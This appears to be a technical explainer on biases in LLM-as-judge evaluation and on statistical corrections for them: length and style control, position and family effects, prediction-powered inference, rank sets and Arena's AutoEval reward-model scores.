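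Suppose a system's strength is 0.4 below the anchor's, its length coefficient is 1, and its answers are long enough for the tanh to equal 0.7. If we ignore the prompt term, the judge prefers the system with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.7) = 57%. Without the length term, this falls to σ(−0.4) = 40%, so the system now seems worse than the anchor instead of better.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to answer concisely, normally or in as much detail as possible.

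| | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, raw win rate | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, raw win rate | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from writing more. Claude 2.1 still gained, which could mean that some length bias remains or that its more detailed answers were better.

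GPT-4-0613, whose answers were just over half as long as the anchor's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Across 38 systems, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this improvement was 0.07, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes. It added four features to Arena's Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then put on a common scale. Before scaling, a 20-token gap gives a difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

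Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The correction lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Arena-Hard then added these features to its model of the judge's verdicts, a correction called style control. Without it, Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.5 normally and 53.5 when told to give more detail. With it, the scores were 41.7 and 39.8, so asking for detail no longer raised the score. Asking for more formatting lowered the controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. Either the formatting made the answers worse, or the correction subtracted too much.

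Style control also raised Arena-Hard's tau with Arena from 0.853 to 0.937 for 20 systems, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 8 more of the 190 pairs. But the human ranking was style-controlled too, so the result shows that the judge and the voters agree more after the same adjustment to both, not that the adjusted ranking is closer to the truth.

LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with real quality, for example when a longer answer includes reasoning steps that the question needs. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later extended the approach to the tone of answers, has the same caveat. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* reports that length affects judges' verdicts through the amount of information in a response. A length correction may therefore remove some of the credit for information that the reader wanted.

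The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to a standard Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chats. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another human-vote leaderboard, which corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. Loading time is an easier case because a delay doesn't itself improve the text, although users may still care about the wait.

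### Estimating position and family effects

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) estimated several effects together on MT-Bench data. The last column shows these estimates converted to a response's chance of beating an equally good one.

| Feature of a response | Estimated effect | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Appears first | −0.165 | 46% |
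| Is longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | 54% |
| Comes from the judge's developer | +0.411 | 60% |

Position affected the ranking because the schedule was uneven. Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B did the opposite. The rankings with and without the corrections had a tau of 0.80, meaning they ordered a tenth of the system pairs differently.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these estimates. The printed 95% interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero, although the upper end is probably a misprint for −0.076. The paper gives no interval for the family effect. It reports that models from the judge's developer received the largest upward corrections, but removing an advantage should lower their scores. It also doesn't compare the corrected MT-Bench ranking with human votes.

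A family effect may not be a preference for the family itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had judges rate selections made by models instead of text written by them. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were rating. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

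### OSCAR

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied what happens when a ranking combines several judges and ignores position. Their model starts from the judge-weighting method, in which $\gamma_k$ is how strongly judge $k$ responds to differences in strength, and adds three terms for each judge:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(s_a - s_b) + \beta_k^{\text{pos}} + \beta_k^{\text{len}} L + \beta_k^{\text{fam}} F\big).$$

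$L$ is the difference in log length between the two responses. $F$ is 1 if only the first response comes from the judge's model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise.

The team reanalysed 65,208 verdicts that Xu, Tan and colleagues had released alongside the weighting method. In one dataset, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B judged pairs in both orders and picked the response shown first in more than 99% of those verdicts. A model without a position term treats such verdicts as random noise, so it estimates a $\gamma_k$ near zero and gives the judge almost no weight.

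Showing each pair in both orders doesn't fully solve this. Let $D$ be the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first response minus the share in which it picks the second. For a small difference in strength, averaging over both orders multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about

$$1 - D^2.$$

This is because a strong position bias pushes the judge's probabilities towards 0 or 1, where a difference in quality changes them less. Suppose a judge with $\gamma_k = 1$ picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, so that $D = 0.8$. If one response is better by 0.5, it wins 94% of the time when shown first and 15% when shown second. Its average win rate is about 55%, compared with 62% under a judge without position bias. The fitted sensitivity falls to roughly 36% of its true value.

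With one judge, this makes systems look closer without changing their order, but with several, it gives less weight to judges that may be good at recognizing quality. In a test of 15 judges on separate prompts, the measured loss of sensitivity closely matched the formula.

On MT-Bench, adding the position term moved GPT-4 above claude-v1. This corrected one of 15 pairs and made the ranking of the six systems match the human ranking exactly. The term also reduced the error in predicting judges' verdicts on new prompts by 14% to 23% across the four datasets. The length and family terms helped much less, lowering the error on MT-Bench from 0.4366 to 0.4363.

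Liu and colleagues prove that OSCAR's family term cannot always separate a system's quality from the judges' family bias. Suppose systems A and B come from different families, each family also has one judge, and every comparison ends 50–50. The systems may be equally good and the judges neutral. Or A may be better by 1, with the judge from A's family biased against A by 1 and the judge from B's family biased towards B by 1. Both explanations predict the same verdicts. A judge from a third family can separate them only if it has no preference between the two families.

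### Why judges' verdicts can't separate length from quality

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that length has the same problem. In the paper's model, each response has its own unknown quality $\theta$ and one fixed length $x$. For any number $\delta$, adding $\delta x$ to the quality of every response and subtracting $\delta$ from the judge's bonus per unit of length leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. When the judge compares $a$ with $b$, the first change raises $a$'s predicted advantage by $\delta(x_a - x_b)$ and the second lowers it by the same amount. If a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, the long answer may be better by 1 and the judge indifferent to length, or the two may be equally good and the long one may get a bonus of 1 for its extra length. The long answer may even be worse by 0.5 and get a bonus of 1.5.

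The same argument applies to systems if the length of each system's answers never varies. In this invented example, A and C always write long answers, and B and D always write short ones.

| System | Answers | Strength from the judge's verdicts | Strength after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| B | Short | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | Long | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| D | Short | −1.6 | −1.6 |

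The long-answer systems average 0.6 and the short-answer systems −0.6, so the correction treats the whole difference of 1.2 as bias and subtracts it from A and C. If the judge really gives long answers a bonus of 1.2, the corrected ranking is right and B is best. But a judge with no length bias would give the same verdicts if A's answers were both longer and better, and the correction would then wrongly move the best system out of first place.

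A regression program still gives a single answer because designers usually add a prior, which favors some parameter values over others before the program sees any data. With a weak prior on $c$, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat{c} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the apparent strength in the judge's verdicts. This amounts to assuming that true quality and length are uncorrelated.

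Collecting more verdicts doesn't help determine $c$. Xu, Zeng and colleagues checked 48 sets of judges' verdicts, the largest of which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every set, they could change $c$ by up to 1 in either direction, refit the qualities, and explain the verdicts exactly as well as before.

Unlike other biases, position bias can be measured without human labels, because a designer can swap two responses without changing either of them. If the verdict changes with the order, the quality of the responses can't be the reason. *DIAL* (2026) relies on this difference. It estimates the effect of order from judges' verdicts but uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the result with people's preferences.

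### Does this rule out length-controlled AlpacaEval?

The exact proof doesn't cover AlpacaEval, because a system's answers there have many different lengths. The regression can use that variation to estimate a length coefficient from whether the system does better on prompts where its answer is unusually long, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on a prior. But this also assumes that the system's longer answers aren't better ones, apart from what the prompt term explains, which is false if the system writes more when it knows more.

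Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit this assumption. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the anchor's and about as long. The bad answers were now all short, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that the system would do well at equal length. The correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

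The exact proof does apply to system rankings when a feature never varies within a system. A single judge's preference for its own developer's systems is such a feature.

### Where the correction helps and where it hurts

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested the correction on single responses whose quality they knew. They built answers about the Moon from six true or false statements each and added empty phrases to about half, so length had almost no relation to quality. They also used two existing datasets, SummEval (summaries scored by humans) and Nectar (answers ranked by GPT-4), in which longer responses tended to be better. The table shows what share of the truly best responses each method put at the top.

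| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moon answers, judged by Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 82% |
| Moon answers, judged by GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 76% |
| Moon answers, judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| SummEval | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar | 58% | 52% |

The correction helped judges that strongly preferred wordy answers, as long as wordiness was irrelevant to quality. It slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which mildly preferred brief answers. Seven of the fifteen judges, including GPT-5.1, found all five of the best Moon answers with or without it, though the team tested some of these judges on only one or two sets of answers. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the settings. A designer without trusted labels doesn't know this correlation.

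### A test and a better design

One solution is to test the correction on a few comparisons with trustworthy verdicts from people or a much stronger judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues recommend using the correction only if the corrected scores agree with these verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

With 40 trusted comparisons, the test allowed the correction in 59% of cases where it was appropriate and in none where it wasn't. With five comparisons, it made two wrong decisions in 6,000. The 6,000 decisions came from only 60 sets of responses, so a true error rate of up to 6% per set remains plausible even with more labels. The test is cautious, but it needs labels unless the designer is willing to trust another judge.

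The other solution is to give the judge the same content in a short and a long version. Both versions have the same quality, so $\theta$ cancels when the judge compares them, leaving

$$P(\text{long version shown first wins}) = \sigma\big(c\,(x_{\text{long}} - x_{\text{short}}) + \kappa\big).$$

Showing the pair in both orders then separates $c$ from $\kappa$. GPT-4o-mini chose the wordier version in every such pair, but it favored responses without obvious filler. A coefficient for one kind of extra length may therefore not apply to another.

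This method requires no human verdicts, but the two versions must be equally good. Xu, Zeng and colleagues could ensure this because they assembled the answers from a fixed list of statements. Shortening a real chatbot's answer may remove a useful example or a needed warning, and a preference for the original would then be justified.

### Grades have a similar limit

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when grades can recover the right ranking without human labels. If a judge only marks answers as right or wrong, it accepts a share $f + \pi(t-f)$ of a system's answers, where $\pi$ is the system's true accuracy and $t$ and $f$ are the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. As long as $t$ exceeds $f$ and both are the same for every system, a more accurate system gets a higher score. But $f$ can differ between systems. In the solar-cell study,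 Claude Opus 5.5 accepted wrong answers far more often from the SQL system than from the systems that only searched articles.

With three or more grades, a judge's scores may not show which system is better, even if the judge treats all systems alike. Suppose system A gets grades of 1, 2 and 3 on 20%, 60% and 20% of its answers, and system B on 40%, 15% and 45%. If the judge is perfect, B is better, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. But if the judge wrongly gives a 1 to a fifth of the answers that deserve a 2, A is better, with a true average of 2.15 against 2.09.

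Vossler and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the ranking under different assumptions about the judge's errors. If two systems keep their order under every plausible assumption, the designer can be more confident in that order.

### What the adjustments are still good for

Correcting for position is worthwhile whenever the data contain both orders. Correcting for length and style can also expose easy ways to gain points. If a developer's new version beats the old one only because its answers are longer, its lead should shrink after correction. The developer can then read some of the answers to check whether the extra text is useful.

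Regression can also compare judges. If two judges score the same responses and one favors long answers much more, the quality of the responses can't explain the difference, provided both judges' scores depend equally strongly on quality. The comparison shows that the judges' preferences differ, but not which judge weights length correctly.

A corrected ranking may also be the one someone needs. Dubois and colleagues' win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a system's answers if both systems' answers had the same length. That is relevant to a company that plans to limit the length of its chatbot's answers, but less so to one that wants to know which system is better without such a limit.

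To show which system is better in general, a designer can publish the ranking with and without the correction and calculate how much bias would change the order. In the four-system example, A leads B by 0.6 before correction. B is better only if the judge's bonus for long answers exceeds 0.6, which means the judge would choose the longer of two equally good answers more than 65% of the time. If the judge chooses the longer version 58% of the time in a test with short and long versions of the same content, the bonus is about 0.3 and A stays first.

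## How much do human labels improve a judge's ranking?

A few hundred human votes can show how far a judge overrates or underrates a system, even if nobody knows why. Suppose a judge gives system A a 62% win rate against system B over 10,000 battles, and people vote on 400 of them, chosen at random. On those 400, the judge gives A a 61% win rate and the voters give it 54%, so the judge seems to overrate A by 7 points. Subtracting 7 points from the judge's overall 62% gives an estimate of 55% for A's win rate with human voters.

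This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 paper by Anastasios Angelopoulos and others. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) note in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that another team proposed an equivalent method in 2018 for older measures such as BLEU, where it made human labels only about 10% more efficient. PPI corrects the judge's total error, whether it comes from length, formatting or something else. That makes it safer than subtracting a length effect, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues found can make a ranking worse if people also value length.

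Let $s$ be the human verdict on a battle (1 if A wins, 0 if B wins) and $\tilde{s}$ the judge's verdict. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j).$$

The first term is the judge's average over $N$ battles, and the second is the average human-minus-judge difference over the $n$ battles with human votes. The formula strictly requires the two sets of battles to be separate, but when only 400 of the 10,000 battles have human votes, the overlap makes almost no difference.

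This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as people vote on a random sample of the battles. If they voted only on battles with short answers, the correction would miss any errors the judge makes on long ones. PPI also treats human votes as the truth, so it reproduces their flaws.

### What the judge adds to the votes

The same calculation can start from the human votes: 54 + (62 − 61) = 55. The judge gave A a win rate of 61% on the 400 battles and 62% on all 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were a little unfavorable to A. PPI therefore raises the human figure by one point, and this adjustment is the judge's only contribution, however many battles it has judged.

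Its contribution can even make the estimate worse. The variance of the PPI estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s} - s)}{n}.$$

With thousands of battles the first part is tiny, but the second is large if the judge and the voters often disagree on single battles. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's adjustment by a number $\lambda$, so that the estimate becomes 54 + $\lambda$ × (62 − 61). With $\lambda = 0$ the designer ignores the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ the method is plain PPI. The value that gives the most precise estimate is

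$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde{s})}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{s})}.$$

The table applies this to the example. The last two columns show how many human votes it would take to get an equally precise estimate without a judge.

| Battles on which judge and voters disagree | Best $\lambda$ | Value of 400 votes with plain PPI | Value of 400 votes with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
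| 10% | 0.79 | 950 | 1,060 |
| 15% | 0.69 | 640 | 760 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 390 | 520 |
| 35% | 0.28 | 280 | 440 |

If the judge and the voters disagree on 15% of battles, the best estimate is 54.7%, with a 95% interval of ±3.5 points. The 400 votes alone give 54% ± 4.9, so B could still be better. The judge's own figure, 62% ± 1, has the narrowest interval of the three but is probably wrong. At 35% disagreement, plain PPI is much worse than ignoring the judge, and even with the best $\lambda$ the judge adds the equivalent of only 40 votes.

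These votes correct the judge's error for only one pair of systems. Because of system bias, correcting a whole leaderboard requires votes on every system in it.

### Sets of possible ranks

Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) extend PPI to whole leaderboards in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*. Their method gives each system a rank set, which is the range of places it could plausibly hold. It first uses PPI to estimate every system's win rate against a randomly chosen other system, counting a tie as no win. It also estimates how the errors in these win rates vary together. It then treats system $a$ as clearly different from system $b$ if

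$$|\hat\theta_a - \hat\theta_b| > \sqrt{\chi^2_{k,1-\alpha}\,(\Sigma_{aa} + \Sigma_{bb} - 2\Sigma_{ab})}.$$

The expression in parentheses is the variance of the difference between the two win rates. The factor $\chi^2_{k,1-\alpha}$ is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution for $k$ systems, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. Counting the systems that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse then gives the two ends of a system's rank set, as in Arena's rank spreads.

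In this invented example, a gap has to exceed 8 points to count as clear.

| System | Estimated win rate | Clearly better systems | Clearly worse systems | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 57% | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 50% | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 32% | A, B, C | none | 4 |

Chatzi and colleagues prove that, with enough human votes, the rank sets simultaneously contain every system's true rank with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This guarantee makes the method cautious. With 12 systems and $\alpha = 0.05$, the gap between two systems must exceed 4.6 standard errors to separate them, compared with 1.96 for a single pair chosen in advance. A common alternative, dividing the 5% error probability equally among the 66 pairs, would require only about 3.4.

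The team tested the method on early Chatbot Arena votes for 12 systems, ranging from GPT-4 to small models such as Alpaca-13B. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In each of 1,000 repetitions, the team drew 6,336 battles, or 96 per pair of systems, and gave the method human votes on only 990 of them. As a baseline, the team calculated rank sets from the human votes on all 6,336 battles.

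The team then checked which rank appeared most often in each system's rank sets. With only the judges' verdicts, this rank differed from the baseline for 7 of the 12 systems. With GPT-4 as the judge, those seven included the two best systems. Adding the 990 human votes reduced the number to 3. The rank sets from GPT-4 alone were narrower than the corrected ones, which made them look more certain, but they were wrong more often.

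Most of this improvement came from the votes themselves. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to the 990 votes balanced narrow rank sets and agreement with the baseline somewhat better than the votes alone did, but adding GPT-3.5's verdicts did not. The baseline included the same 990 votes, which favors any method that uses them.

Even a small bias in the judge can upset a full ranking. In a simulation with eight systems, the team created a biased judge by shifting each system's true win rate by a random amount of up to 5 points, then drew 50,000 comparisons. The judge's rank sets were supposed to contain all the true ranks 90% of the time but did so only 38% of the time. This coverage fell to 13% with shifts of up to 10 points and to zero with shifts of up to 30 points. Adding human votes brought coverage closer to the 90% target, and adding more votes brought it closer still.

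### Why a judge can't replace more than half of the labels

Correcting the judge matters most for new systems, which may be better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can then reverse the ranking. Suppose the judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, gets 800 right, and uses its answers as the answer key. Systems A and B both get those 800 right. Of the other 200, A gets 50 right and B gets 100. B is therefore more accurate, with 900 right answers to A's 850. But on those 200 questions the key marks wrong answers as right, so A scores 950 and B scores 900.

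| | Correct answers | Answers that match the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 850 | 950 |
| System B | 900 | 900 |

On the last 200 questions, a system matches the judge only by making the same mistake, so B loses points when it answers correctly. Real systems don't fit this pattern perfectly, but Dorner and colleagues found something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They ranked ten of the best systems of July 2024 using the answers of Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, and the order changed a lot.

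PPI can correct such errors, but Dorner and colleagues prove that at the frontier it can't save more than half of the human labels. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Every response is either good or bad, and the judge's verdict is also one or the other.
- The human labels are correct and cover a random sample.
- The method gives unbiased estimates and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts.
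- The judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system gives good responses.

Under the first three assumptions, no method beats PPI with the best $\lambda$. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, it makes each human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and the judge's verdicts. The fourth assumption implies that $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so each label is worth at most two.

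A judge can be quite accurate without being very informative. If a system gets 90% of questions right, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, even though its verdicts don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. A more useful judge with the same accuracy might, out of 1,000 answers, reject all 100 wrong ones and also 100 right ones. That is the most informative way to make 100 mistakes, but a rejected answer still has an even chance of being right. The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label combined with the verdicts is as useful as 1.8 human labels without them.

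If the judge is exactly as accurate as the system, a label's value is at most twice the system's accuracy, which is 1.4 when both are 70% accurate and 1.98 when both are 99% accurate. Better judges therefore don't remove the limit as long as the systems improve too.

These are best cases, and a judge that often agrees with human labels may not reduce the number needed. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and a judge rejects 10% of its answers at random. The judge then reports the correct accuracy and agrees with the human labels on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed. The designer would need human labels even to find out that the reported accuracy was correct.

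Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real data. On MMLU, the value of a label was often far below two, and exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker system. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging six chatbots, it came close to two for some systems but never exceeded it. Having Llama-3.1-405B give probabilities instead of right-or-wrong verdicts helped, but the value remained below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

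### Does the limit apply to win rates?

The theorem also covers battles, but its fourth assumption fits them less well. For a system that wins 54% of its battles, the assumption holds only if the judge agrees with voters on at most 54% of battles, and most useful judges agree more often. This is why 400 votes could be worth 1,060 in the first row of the earlier table.

In practice, judges rarely agree with voters often enough to exceed the limit. If two systems are equally good and the judge's errors are balanced, $\rho$ equals Cohen's kappa. Doubling the value of a vote then requires a kappa of 0.71, which means agreeing with voters on 85% of battles. The best judge in Han and Kim's study of Arena battles had a kappa of 0.30, which would make 100 votes worth only about 110. Ties make this figure approximate.

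The savings can be larger when judging a response is much easier than producing it, or when the systems are weak. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit for PPI rises from two to four. A judge trained for the task may also exceed the limit with enough training data.

Choosing which responses people label can also help. Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups, for example by how confident the judge is, and estimates the judge's error in each group. Dorner and colleagues found that here too, for the best systems, sampling with a judge rarely needed fewer than half as many labels as stratified sampling without one.

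### Bounds on the judge's error rates

Another way to save labels is to accept a small bias in return for less noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this when estimating a system's failure rate $\theta$, such as the share of its answers that are unsafe. A judge that flags a share $t$ of the real failures and a share $f$ of the acceptable answers flags $f + (t-f)\theta$ of all answers, by the same formula as for right-or-wrong grades. Someone who knows $t$ and $f$ can solve this for $\theta$. If the judge flags 20% of answers, with $t = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the failure rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%.

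The estimates of $t$ and $f$ come from a small number of human labels, so they can be wrong. If $f$ were really 5%, the failure rate would be 20%. Earlier methods either put the estimated rates straight into the formula or fit $t$, $f$ and $\theta$ together without restrictions, so a few unusual labels can change the result a lot.

Shen and colleagues first calculate a plausible range for each of the judge's two rates, $t$ and $f$. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 20 failures, of which the judge flagged 16. It also flagged 8 of the 80 acceptable answers. Their 75% intervals then restrict $t$ to between about 67% and 87%, and $f$ to between about 7% and 15%. They choose the values of $t$, $f$ and $\theta$ that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping $t$ and $f$ within their ranges. More labels narrow the ranges. If a range misses the true rate, the estimate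 is biased. For a system that rarely fails, an error in $f$ does the most harm, because $f$ applies to nearly all its answers.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true failure rate) was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI and similar methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and bounding the error rates separately in each group reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Achieving a 30% reduction by adding human labels would take roughly 40% more of them.

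These tests used weak systems and much stronger judges. For example, Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers of Alpaca-7B. The benefit could be smaller for systems as good as the judge. The study also estimated one failure rate at a time and didn't rank any systems. A method with a lower average error could still rank two close systems in the wrong order if its bias were larger for one of them.

### Training the judge on human votes

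Human votes on old systems can also train a judge for new ones. In *Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards*, Arena (2026) announced on 30 July that it would publish provisional scores from a reward model. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once it has enough human votes.

Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes. It says that its text model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To score a new system, Arena follows four steps, which take less than an hour:

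1. It samples real prompts from its site, each with a response that another system has already given.
2. The new system answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both responses, and the difference between the scores becomes a probability. A difference of 0.5, for example, counts as 62% of a win.
4. Arena combines these partial wins with the human votes on other systems and calculates the new system's score in the usual way.

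Arena tested AutoEval on systems that the reward model couldn't have learned about, by training a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scoring the systems released after that. The correlation between the AutoEval and human-vote rankings of these systems was above 0.98, and most of the AutoEval scores fell well within the confidence intervals of the human-vote scores.

A high correlation is easier to reach when the systems vary widely in quality, as these probably did. According to Arena's changelog, the systems that joined the text leaderboard in May and June included Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM, and Claude Fable 5. Arena later listed them at 1306 and 1506 points, so Claude Fable 5 should win 76% of battles between them. If the test systems were spread evenly over those 200 points, the correlation could be 0.98 even with typical errors of about 12 points per system.

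Arena's results for pairs of systems are more informative. In a test with over 40 systems, AutoEval picked the better system in a pair more than 90% of the time when their true scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. This suggests its errors were usually smaller than 12 points. A 15-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, so AutoEval can detect quite small differences. Arena's human votes couldn't establish which system was better either when the two were within 5 points of each other.

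But many of the best systems are closer than that. On the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, the top ten ranged from 1527 to 1501 points. Of their 45 pairs, 29 were within 10 points of each other and only 11 were more than 15 apart. Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose promising models from a large pool before testing them with people, and the results support this use better than using it to identify the best system.

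Arena's test also covers only systems released within about three months of the end of the training data. Arena says that voters' preferences change over time and that differences between systems become subtler as the systems improve, so it has to keep adapting the reward model. The reward model could still score a new system with an unusual style far too high or too low, and Arena can't measure that error until people vote on the system.

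With PPI, Arena could use the first of those votes to estimate the reward model's error for that system, instead of waiting until there are enough to replace the AutoEval score. If a general-purpose judge agrees with voters on 65% of battles between two equally good systems, and the reward model on 74%, then 100 votes would give about the same precision as 110 votes alone when combined with the general-purpose judge, and about the same as 130 when combined with the reward model.
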